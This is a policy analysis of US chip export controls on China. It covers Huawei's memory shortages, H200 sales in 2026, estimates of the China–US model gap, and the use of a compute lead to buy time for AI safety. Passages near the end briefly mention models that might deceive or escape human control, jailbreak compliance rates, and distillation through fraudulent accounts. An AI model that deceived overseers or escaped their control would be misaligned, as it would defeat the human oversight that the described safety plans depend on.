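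China's chip industry still struggles with quality. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026), which draws on a test of an Ascend 950PR for the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that Huawei sells the 950 in many variants because only a fraction of the logic dies and memory stacks meet the intended specification. Nvidia also sorts its logic dies by quality, but Huawei has to sort the memory too, and pairs weaker memory with weaker dies.

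Memory is the tighter limit. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume, though the country's memory makers had a record year in other products. Stan (2026), in *HBM smuggling*, relayed a report from The Information that Huawei had asked some customers to find the memory for their chips themselves. A broker in Shenzhen said that one unit of HBM3E, which had sold for several hundred dollars a year earlier, now cost about $4,000. The report relies on anonymous dealers, but it is consistent with Huawei's admission at a company conference in September that supply could not keep up (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

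Huawei asks customers to supply their own parts, so it is not short of customers. On this evidence, American chip sales would have done little to reduce the number of chips Huawei made in 2026, and a ban could do little to increase it.

At the same conference, Huawei moved the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, forward by three quarters, from the end of 2027 to the beginning of that year. By McGuire's reading of Huawei's plans, the 960 will be its first chip to beat an H200 in processing power or memory speed. Supporters of sales can take the earlier date as a sign that Huawei is speeding up, but it doesn't show how many chips Huawei can make. Huawei has told some customers that the chip will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, which neither company is allowed to sell to China.

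Chinese memory production should grow quickly after 2026, but Epoch AI doesn't expect that to close the gap with Nvidia. It estimates that by 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Chinese makers can supply, and will get nine times as much processing power from each gigabyte. Together, these gaps mean that if Huawei relied on Chinese memory, it would make about 1% as much compute as Nvidia. Smuggling in ten times as much memory as Chinese makers supply would raise that to only about 11%.

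### What happened when Washington allowed sales

In 2026 the United States stopped withholding H200s, but Chinese companies still received very few. Early in the year Beijing authorised Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance to buy 400,000, according to Wang and Delach's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a review of Chinese commentary for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The companies did not order the chips while the licences remained restrictive. Chinese officials also considered requiring companies to buy a quota of domestic chips with every H200 order.

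By July officials had lowered the ceiling, telling companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, and should favour Chinese chips for inference. In November, AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, reported about 10,000 H200s each for several companies and about 600,000 still in Hong Kong. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* adds that Hong Kong doesn't have the electricity to run the chips that must stay there.

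Chinese companies wanted more Nvidia chips. AsiaOne reported that by the end of October sellers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan, or about $900,000, for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that export rules allow, with a combined list price of over $35 billion. This demand suggests that Chinese companies couldn't get enough good chips at home.

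No one can observe what Huawei would have sold if all 600,000 H200s had reached China. Together, those H200s have about two thirds of the processing power of the chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year. But given Huawei's shortages, it would probably still have sold every chip it made, and China would have ended the year with much more compute. Opponents of sales expected this, and little, if anything, in the events of 2026 contradicts them.

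The year's events did more to weaken the claim that sales keep China dependent. Chinese companies kept trying to buy Nvidia chips at very high prices, which showed the dependence the White House had counted on, but Beijing mostly refused to let them. For Huawei, a Chinese limit on imports has the same effect as an American ban on exports, because either one reserves the home market for Chinese chips. Lifting the American ban therefore exposed Huawei to very little new competition.

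Washington may still be partly to blame for the refusal. When it stopped H20 sales in April 2025, Chinese companies that had built their systems around the chip lost their supply. If it had allowed steady sales since 2022, Beijing might have worried less about imports, though its chip fund and its target for core components suggest it would have worried anyway.

### The argument inside China

Chinese writers have debated whether China should buy American chips. Those who favour buying H200s think China has enough engineers and ideas but too little compute. A July 2025 interview in *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, conceded that the Nvidia chip then available to Chinese buyers wasn't adequate for training trillion-parameter models. *Securities Times*, a financial paper, reported that companies still preferred the H100 and H200 for heavy training work.

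Wang and Delach found more scepticism in the official press. *Economic Daily*, a state newspaper, argued in December 2025 that a temporary relaxation could not repair the distrust caused by erratic American policy. Other commentators feared that Nvidia's return would divert orders from Chinese chipmakers just as they needed large customers to test and improve their products. China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, which Nvidia denied. Chinese critics also worry about CUDA's hold on developers, for the same reasons American supporters of sales welcome it.

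These sources lean towards the government's view, since state media rarely argue against it, and the companies' orders suggest otherwise. But they do support the White House's belief that Beijing, too, expects imports to weaken Chinese chipmakers. This is a problem for the American plan, because the more convincingly Washington argues that sales will keep China dependent, the more reason Beijing has to refuse them.

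Beijing's compromise is to use H200s for training and Chinese chips for inference, which suits it better than relying entirely on either. Chinese developers get foreign compute for training, where Huawei's Ascend chips are weakest, while Huawei keeps a large market in which to sell chips and improve its software. This is a poor outcome for the seller, because exports add to Chinese compute where it is most useful and do little to delay China's switch to domestic chips.

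### DeepSeek moves its users to Ascend

On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek published the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, and said the chips were already handling substantial live traffic. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports a two-hour sample in which requests averaged about 98,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The median wait for the first token of a reply was 277 milliseconds, and the rest arrived at about 138 tokens a second. The system had already processed and stored most of the input, which makes the work much lighter.

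DeepSeek also put the revenue at 118 yuan (roughly $18) per chip per hour at off-peak prices, according to *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码*, a notice from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体. The chips were 950DTs, for which Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000, so a chip that stayed this busy would earn back its price in about seven weeks, before electricity and other costs. DeepSeek reported these figures itself, and they cover only two hours. If they are close to typical, Chinese companies have a commercial reason to buy Ascends for inference even without a government order.

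DeepSeek's work with Huawei is the strongest recent evidence that a shortage of American chips helps Huawei. Shan and Patel describe the two companies as complementary because Huawei lacks a leading AI developer to prove its chips and DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs". They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2027 or 2028. The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei's AI Chips* reports that DeepSeek is also helping to design future Ascend chips. If DeepSeek had had plenty of H200s, its engineers would probably have spent less time on this work.

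It has not abandoned Nvidia, however. The published software also runs on Blackwell chips, and switching chips is easier for running a finished model than for training one. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicted that Chinese developers would keep training on Western chips for at least a few years whenever they could get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. One possible exception is Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, which says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is technically plausible.

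### Controls on chips and controls on machines

American rules restrict finished AI chips, the memory that goes into them and the machines that make both. A ban on finished chips leads customers to turn to Huawei, but the limits on memory and machines keep Huawei from meeting that demand.

Controls on machines and memory also encourage domestic substitution, through the same mechanism Liu and colleagues found in 2007. If SMIC can't buy a Dutch machine, Chinese toolmakers gain a customer. The effect depends on how hard the product is to copy. Epoch AI expects Chinese memory makers to narrow Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, but it doesn't expect China to make its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. Controls on lithography therefore look the most durable. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress that covers chipmaking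 equipment, would probably affect Huawei's output more than the proposed ban on Blackwell sales.

The case for selling chips to slow Huawei could become stronger once Huawei has enough memory to meet Chinese demand, because imports would then take customers from it. By then, the H200 may not be good enough to win those customers. If the training version of the Ascend 960 arrives in early 2027 and Huawei can make it in quantity, Nvidia will need to offer a better chip, which the AI Overwatch Act would forbid until at least the middle of 2028.

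## How far does more compute lengthen the lead in AI models?

Anyone with good shipping data can estimate how much chip sales reduce the American compute advantage. Their effect on the lead in AI models is less certain, because it depends on how many months of progress a given amount of compute is worth. A simple formula gives an upper limit on that number of months. Testers have measured how far Chinese models trail American ones, and the gap is less than half that limit.

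### What developers do with their chips

A developer divides its chips between training new models, running experiments and serving finished models to users.

The largest training runs have grown fastest. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute behind leading language models has increased fivefold every year since 2020. A developer can enlarge a run by using more chips, better chips or more time, but Epoch AI thinks runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense.

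Before a large training run, researchers test changes, such as a new network design or a different mix of training data, on small models. Most changes don't help, and some that help a small model fail on a large one. A developer with more chips can test more ideas and test them closer to full size. Published figures for training compute usually cover only the final run, so they leave out these experiments.

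Running a finished model takes chips, whether the users are customers or the developer's own staff, who use it to write code and analyse experiments. A company that is short of chips has to choose between serving customers and doing research. By late July 2026 Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, had stopped accepting new subscribers for lack of compute, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *US-Chinese AI model*, a university's summary of South China Morning Post reporting.

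### From a compute ratio to months

Suppose the compute used for leading models grows by a factor *g* each year, and the leader has *R* times as much compute as its rival. The rival can now train the models that the leader could train when the leader had 1/*R* of its present compute. That was *t* years ago, where *g* multiplied by itself *t* times equals *R*. Solving for *t* gives the lead in years:

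*t* = ln(*R*) / ln(*g*)

With *g* at 5, a 10-to-1 compute advantage gives a lead of 17 months and a 4-to-1 advantage gives a lead of 10 months, so falling from 10 to 1 to 4 to 1 shortens the lead by about 7 months. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6 for *g*, which puts the reduction between 6 and 8 months.

| American compute advantage | Lead if *g* = 4 | Lead if *g* = 5 | Lead if *g* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
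| 23 to 1 | 27 months | 23 months | 21 months |
| 15 to 1 | 23 months | 20 months | 18 months |
| 10 to 1 | 20 months | 17 months | 15 months |
| 4 to 1 | 12 months | 10 months | 9 months |

The top three rows match the earlier example of capped sales: no exports, the main cap, and the wider cap for every eligible chip. At *g* = 5, sales up to the main cap shorten the model lead by at most three months, and sales up to the wider cap shorten it by at most six.

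The same fall in the ratio will shorten the lead by more months if training compute grows more slowly. Developers have been making their training runs about 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI expected them to reach the nine-month limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, *g* would drop from 5 to about 3.6, and a fall in the ratio from 10:1 to 4:1 would shorten the lead by almost nine months.

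Growth could slow further after that. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5 times a year, by Epoch AI's count. The top developers have increased their computing power faster by taking a larger share of the world's chips, and Epoch AI expects their growth to depend more on total production once that share is large. If *g* fell to 2.5, the same loss of advantage would shorten the lead by a full year.

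### How far behind the Chinese models are

On Epoch AI's index, which combines results from many tests into one score, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models released up to December 2025 trailed by seven months on average, and the gap stayed between four and 14 months.

In May 2026, CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading models. It used nine tests, including two that it had kept from developers or knew to be uncontaminated. CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together so that it can compare models that took different tests.

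The next strong Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier in December 2025. In cyber skills it matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier in February. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, also found that it matched Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks. On long tasks, in which an AI has to work its way through a whole network, it matched a model three months older than Opus 4.6. UK AISI had found gaps of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

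A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the CCP cites an American developer's finding that the newest open model from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had appeared five months earlier.

| Tester | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average |
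| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, all subjects | about 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, all subjects | about 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, cyber | about 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| House committees, citing a US developer | Zhipu's newest open model, exploits | about 5 months |

### Why the measurements differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On 30 hard competition problems in mathematics, CAISI measured 98.6% for GLM-5.2 and 97.1% for Claude Opus 4.8. Both scores were close to the maximum, so the test could not show a gap. PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, is a private test, so developers can't train on its questions, even by accident. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, Opus 4.8 60.7% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 78.0%.

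Press reports often give the gap as a difference in test scores, such as Stanford's 2.7 points, which doesn't convert into months. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported about 3%. China Daily is a state newspaper, but its figure is consistent with Stanford's.

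Developers' own comparisons are the most flattering. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted 35 tests that Moonshot published with its Kimi K3 model in July. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and Claude Fable 5, a stronger Anthropic model, on 12. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 well behind the best American models. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Given 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, K3 never exploited one to run its own code, while the best models did so with about 20.

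The measured lead also depends on which American model is compared with GLM-5.2. In CAISI's tests, Mythos Preview scored 57.2% of the available points for building exploits, and Opus 4.8 scored 38.1%. Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from general release because of its cyber skills, so comparing GLM-5.2 only with publicly available models would have understated the American lead.

If AI progress keeps accelerating, a lag measured in months could shrink while the difference in what the models can do stays the same or grows. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 index points, which would normally take about seven months to build, since the frontier had been rising by about 14 points a year. American models were evidently improving faster than usual, which let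 them build the same lead in ability in fewer months.

All these estimates are also rough. Epoch AI's score for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max has a range of 13 points, which is nearly a year of progress, so a two-month change from one release to the next is weak evidence of a trend. The Decoder reported in the spring, in *China is falling behind in the AI race*, that CAISI saw the gap widening, and GLM-5.2 narrowed it again within weeks. By late November, Ahmed (2026) was warning of a gap of up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

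### Why a tenfold advantage isn't worth 17 months

A rival can use everything published since the leader trained its model, but the formula assumes it has only the leader's old methods. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 with about 2.1 × 10^25 operations. DeepSeek's V3 model of March 2025 used about a sixth as many and scores 11 points higher on Epoch AI's index.

Better methods add their yearly gain to the denominator of the formula. If they cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year (an assumed rate), the lead becomes ln(*R*) / (ln 5 + ln 3) years. An advantage of 10 to 1 then gives a lead of 10 months instead of 17, and falling to 4 to 1 shortens the lead by four months instead of seven. For better methods alone to reduce the lead at 10 to 1 to the observed seven months, they would have to cut the compute needed to a tenth every year, so something else must be helping Chinese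 developers as well.

A comparison of two models also suggests that extra compute lengthens the lead by less than the original formula predicts. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 16 times as much compute to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking, which was released three months later, in November 2025. The formula predicts a lead of about 20 months from that difference. But the first OpenAI model to beat K2 Thinking's score was o3, released in April 2025, seven months before K2 Thinking. The compute figure for GPT-5 is speculative, and training compute is an imperfect guide to scores even within one country. Epoch AI estimates that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used more than seven times as much compute to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, yet Grok 4 scored lower.

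A developer can train its model on a rival model's answers to a large number of questions, a technique called distillation. The developer gains much of what the rival learned from its experiments without having to run them. A memo from Fudan University (2026) recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The memo also points out that Anthropic used the accusation to argue for chip controls, so the company had a reason to stress it. Other evidence includes a disclosure, described by Just Security, that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect outputs from American models and used outside routers to get around OpenAI's restrictions. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted through distillation.

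A developer can copy only what appears in a model's outputs, and only after gaining access to the model. That may explain why K3 does well on common tests and badly on the hardest exploits, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests. An American developer can therefore protect its lead by keeping its best model in-house for longer. If Washington and the American companies stop the copying, Chinese developers will have to find more of their improvements through their own experiments. Each chip sold to them would then help them more and reduce the American lead by more.

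**Smuggling and rental.** CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) says Chinese developers reduce their chip shortage by smuggling chips and using foreign hardware remotely. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling has increased China's stock of AI compute by about half, which shortens the lead by at most three months in the formula with *g* = 5. The effect of renting is harder to estimate. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses rented compute unless cloud companies have to identify their customers. Rented chips can be more useful for training than smuggled ones because they are already linked in large clusters, and they may include Blackwells, which no Chinese company can legally import. But Washington can cut off access to rented chips, as it began to do with its licensing rule in November.

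### National totals and single sites

The ratio of two countries' compute is also a poor guide to the ratio between their best developers. Epoch AI found that most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading AI developers. American cloud companies rent chips to banks and retailers, and Meta uses many of its own to choose posts and advertisements. If China concentrates its smaller stock on a few developers, those developers are less far behind in compute than China as a whole.

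The size of individual data centres suggests the opposite. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Memphis, the world's largest. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists 81,000 H100-equivalents at the site, and Epoch AI's latest figure for Colossus 2 is 1.5 million, which would put Horinger closer to 5%. According to Epoch AI, the world's largest site in August 2024 had about 80,000, so Horinger is about 27 months behind. It is also growing more slowly. Epoch AI projects that it will have 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, when Meta's Hyperion site should have 3.7 million.

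Chinese models are much less than 27 months behind, which is further evidence that compute alone doesn't determine the lead in models. The Horinger site runs on Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips, but Chinese developers prefer to train on Nvidia chips when they can get them. The site is therefore a better measure of what China can build with Huawei chips than of what DeepSeek or Moonshot can train on.

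### What Chinese developers say about the shortage

Executives at Chinese AI companies have complained about the shortage of advanced chips. In his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Allen (2025) quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who said in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Wang Qi, a vice-president in Tencent's cloud business, called the lack of chips "the most severe problem" in May 2025 and expected tighter controls to widen the gap with the United States in the short term.

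Liang also said that Chinese companies needed two to four times as much compute as American ones to get the same results. Allen attributes this to the H800, the slowed-down chip that Nvidia sold in China at the time. At *g* = 5, a penalty of that size equals a lag of five to ten months, about the whole measured gap.

Executives who want more chips have a reason to exaggerate the shortage, which also gives them an excuse for a weaker model. But these statements are in tension with Beijing's message that China can rely on its own technology, so the speakers had something to lose by making them. The mood was similar in January 2026, when eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reported that Chinese AI leaders were tempering expectations of overtaking the United States.

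Money may matter more than Liang suggested. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* says that limited capital, as well as export controls, holds back Chinese start-ups. American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion, 23 times the Chinese total of $12.4 billion, according to Stanford figures reported in The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). These figures exclude Chinese state funds, but they suggest that some Chinese developers could not have bought as many chips as their American competitors even without controls. If so, selling them H200s would narrow the gap between American and Chinese models by less than their complaints imply.

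### Did scarcity make them more efficient?

Some researchers think the chip shortage helped Chinese developers by forcing them to use computing power more efficiently. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) measured how often developers copied public code for language models to build on it. Around major American policy announcements, weekly copying rose by 0.143 per project among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among American ones. The difference was largest after export controls that directly limited access to chips. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers also shifted towards compressing models, running them more efficiently and adapting them with little extra training.

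The timing fits the argument, but it also fits other causes. Chinese policy had encouraged open-source software before the controls, and the October 2022 rules coincided with the start of the ChatGPT boom. Chinese developers also couldn't count on access to the leading American models, which gave them another reason to prefer models they could download and run themselves. The study reports only an association, and copying code is several steps removed from training a better model.

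Chinese companies have still built a strategy around open models. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes American labs as concentrating on the largest models and China as focusing, partly because of the controls, on open development and rapid use. Releasing a model openly also lets others train it further on their own chips. Jin and colleagues found that outside developers' adapted versions of open models repeatedly matched or beat the official releases, especially among small models. The original developer pays nothing for that extra training and can learn from the results.

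Efficiency does not cancel a compute advantage, however. When DeepSeek publishes a way to train a model with half the compute, an American developer with ten times as many chips can use it too and still train a model ten times as large. Scarcity helps a rival catch up only if the rival finds methods that the leader doesn't learn about or chooses not to use. Chinese developers publish many of their methods and the leading American ones keep most of theirs secret, so the exchange of methods probably favours the Americans.

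The efficiency argument could also support selling chips, since a Chinese developer with plenty of H200s would have less reason to economise. But developers need chips to run the experiments that lead to efficient methods. Chinese developers have ordered hundreds of thousands of H200s, which they would not have done if they thought scarcity was good for them.

### If AI systems do the research

Compute could become more valuable if AI takes over more of the work of improving AI. Today, the number of skilled researchers limits how many ideas a company can pursue, and good researchers can partly make up for a shortage of chips. AI researchers are models running on chips, so a developer with ten times the chips could run ten times as many of them and ten times as many experiments. The developer that already had more compute would then improve its methods faster, and it could keep its best AI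 researcher private so that competitors couldn't copy its answers.

Suppose the leader has 10 times the rival's compute and both sides' methods improve threefold a year, which the earlier formula converts to a lead of 10 months. Automated research then raises the leader's rate to sixfold, while the rival's stays at threefold. Two years later the leader has the equivalent of 40 times the rival's compute, counting its better methods, but its lead has grown only to 13 months, because the leader is progressing faster and each month of lead now represents more improvement. A modest gain in months would therefore accompany a very large gain in what the leader's models can do compared with the rival's.

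This depends on the rival's methods improving no faster than before, which is unlikely. Chinese developers have automated AI researchers of their own, and if their models are four to eight months behind, so are those researchers. Ten times as many automated researchers won't make ten times as many discoveries, because many will try the same ideas and the easiest improvements will be found first. Training runs still take months, and Epoch AI estimates that the largest data centres take about two years to build. Automated research might also find ways to train strong models with much less compute. A leader that kept those methods secret would extend its lead, but if they leaked, they would most help the developer that had been short of chips.

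## How a lead is supposed to make AI development safer

Several plans for developing AI safely assume that the lead will stay with a company or government that takes more care over AI risks than its rivals would. In these plans, the leader reaches dangerous capabilities first, and for some months nobody else has them. It uses that time to make its own systems safe and to prepare others for when its rivals catch up.

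### What the leader does with the time

In outline, the strategy has four steps:

1. The careful actor is ahead when AI models first become able to do serious harm, for example by breaking into important computer systems on their own.
2. It tests its models well enough to discover this before releasing them.
3. It slows down, or stops making more capable models, while it works on safeguards.
4. It helps others to defend themselves before a rival's model can do the same damage.

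The leader uses its lead by slowing down. It can use only the safety-relevant part, which is the time it could give up without a rival overtaking it.

*2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American AI developer Anthropic, describes a small example of the defensive step. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners its Mythos Preview model, which can find software flaws and combine them into attacks. With the model's help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A Chinese open model reportedly matched Mythos Preview's skill at building exploits about five months later. That is enough time to repair a well-staffed browser, but probably not old software that few people maintain.

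The strategy also assumes that the leader is more careful than its rivals. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety test results by 2025. It also cites a CAISI test in which, under a common jailbreak, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures mostly concern misuse by customers, so they are weaker evidence about whether a developer would hold back a model that might escape human control.

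### Amodei's security buffer

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has tied this strategy to chip exports in a series of essays. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, he predicted in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. He argued that if China couldn't get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. If China could get them, both sides would have it, and he feared China would then pull ahead by putting more of its talent and money into military uses.

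He added that a temporary lead might become a lasting one, because AI systems can help build better AI systems. Extending a lead this way conflicts with using it for safety, since a leader that slows down also slows the process that would extend its lead.

Three months later, Amodei made the safety argument in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He hoped that interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model, would produce something like a brain scan that could detect a tendency to deceive. He wanted export controls to create a "security buffer" that would give this research more time. He thought well-enforced controls could give democracies a lead of one or two years, enough to use part of it on interpretability and still reach powerful AI before their rivals. Without the controls, he expected the United States and China to reach powerful AI at the same time, and then neither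 would dare to slow down.

Amodei was confident that interpretability would reach this standard between 2030 and 2035, but thought powerful AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027. A lead of one or two years would not fill that gap of three to nine years. A one-year lead could be enough if Anthropic met its earlier goal, which was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Amodei also argued that partial progress helps, since every advance makes it easier to find a model's faults. In a footnote, he doubted that even companies in democracies would slow down without compelling evidence of danger, given the money at stake.

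Amodei made his sharpest case against chip sales in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which called chips and chipmaking tools the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI. He wrote that China was several years behind in making advanced chips in quantity, and that the critical period for building powerful AI would very likely fall within those years. On this view, selling chips to China would remove the bottleneck when it mattered most. He dismissed the argument for selling chips to spread American technology, comparing it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing had made the casings.

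The argument depends heavily on when the critical period comes. If it came after China had learned to make good chips in quantity, refusing to sell China chips now would help much less.

A lead over China also doesn't help a company whose American competitor is a month behind. To address this, Amodei argues that democracies should bind all their companies to the same rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he proposed that outside testers examine every model trained with more than a set amount of compute. They would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that speeds up the others. The government could block a model that failed. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft, because theft could end a lead overnight.

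The same essay proposes a coalition of democracies whose members share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. Amodei called the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act a good first step. He hoped membership would become attractive enough to draw in countries that are not natural allies, and eventually the whole world.

He also gave a reason why the country behind might not wait. A nation three years behind in AI, he wrote, could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. A Chinese government that believed this would have strong reason to take risks to avoid falling that far behind.

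Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so Amodei has a commercial interest in limiting their compute. That is a reason for some caution about his estimate of what controls can achieve, though the argument doesn't depend on his motives.

### How much time each plan asks for

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants far more time than Amodei does and does not rely on a lead to provide it. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, according to a podcast post by Rodriguez and Cox. The group's *AI 2040* describes what it recommends instead. In it, the American and Chinese governments agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster, and verify that both sides comply. Superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, then arrives in 2040 instead of 2030, which gives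 the two countries a decade to learn how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend.

| Plan | Time it asks for | Where the time comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, April 2025 | 1–2 years | Export controls |
| Amodei, January 2026 | "A few years" | Denying autocracies chips and chipmaking equipment |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | 12–24 months | Tighter export controls, and measures to stop rivals copying American models |
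| AI Futures Project | 10 years | A verified agreement between the United States and China |

A lead of 12 to 24 months would be hard to get from chips alone. If training compute grows fivefold a year and nothing else matters, a 12-month lead requires a compute advantage of 5 to 1, and a 24-month lead requires 25 to 1. If methods also improve threefold a year, as in the earlier example, the required advantages rise to 15 to 1 and 225 to 1. Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times China's compute. Under these assumptions, that would produce a lead of between 11 and 18 months. Anthropic's lower figure of 12 months is therefore plausible, but 24 months would require something besides chips, such as an end to distillation.

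### Where chip sales come in

Selling chips to a rival gives it compute, which shortens the lead, but the revenue pays for research, which can lengthen it. Amodei's plan works only if the compute matters more than the research, because otherwise a ban would shorten the lead. If Huang is right that sales keep the United States ahead, the same safety strategy would favour selling.

The case for sales also depends on when dangerous AI arrives. Chips designed with this year's export revenue would probably not appear before 2029, which is too late to lengthen the lead if powerful AI arrives by 2028, as Anthropic expects. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if there were no agreement, so research funded by that revenue might help a little. Someone who expects dangerous AI in the late 2030s has a much better reason to favour sales.

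If a plan relies on an agreement with China, both governments would need to know roughly how much compute each side had, and every exported chip would add to the total they had to track. Washington could also offer chip sales in return for China's consent. Anthropic thinks talks with China on safety go best when the United States has a large lead. That is plausible if Beijing would bargain to avoid falling further behind, but a government that feared losing might instead put everything into catching up.

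### A nine-month lead as a budget

Suppose an American developer leads a rival by nine months, slightly more than the gap that testers measured in 2026. The developer finds that its newest model is dangerous and stops training stronger ones for six months while it builds safeguards. The rival continues at its usual pace, so the lead is three months when the developer resumes.

If chip exports had already shortened the lead by four months, to five, the rival would catch up a month before the safeguards were ready, and the leader would have to either release the model early or fall behind.

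Selling all 2.3 million H200-equivalents that the January 2026 rule could allow would shorten the lead by roughly four months, if compute grows fivefold and methods improve threefold a year. Selling up to the main cap of 890,000 would shorten it by about two months.

| | Lead at the start | Lead after six months |
|---|---|---|
| No exports | 9 months | 3 months |
| Exports up to the main cap | 7 months | 1 month |
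| Exports that cost four months | 5 months | Rival 1 month ahead |
| The same exports, with the largest likely gain from revenue | about 7.5 months | about 1.5 months |

The last row uses the earlier estimate that $50 billion of annual sales would raise Nvidia's spending by up to 11%. Selling 2.3 million chips at about $22,000 each would bring in that much. If the extra money shortened a two-year design cycle by 11%, American developers would get the next generation of chips about two and a half months sooner. This calculation favors the case for exports, because the real gain would probably be smaller and would arrive years after the loss.

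A prudent leader would hold some of its lead in reserve, because it can't be sure how long the lead is. UK AISI's estimates of how far one Chinese model trailed in cyber skills ranged from four to seven months, so a leader could easily misjudge its own lead by three months. If it kept three months in reserve, a nine-month lead would leave just enough time for the safety programme, and any time lost to chip exports would cut that work short.

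Some ways of being careful use up less of the lead than a full stop. If the leader worked at half speed for six months, it would lose three months, which even a five-month lead would cover. By the same formula, moving a fifth of its compute from new models to safety research would use up about one month. A full stop would use up the most lead, and it is the option that large exports are most likely to make impossible.

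### Trading safety for speed

This budget assumes that the rival carries on as before, whatever the leader does. Game theorists have asked how each side would adjust to the other.

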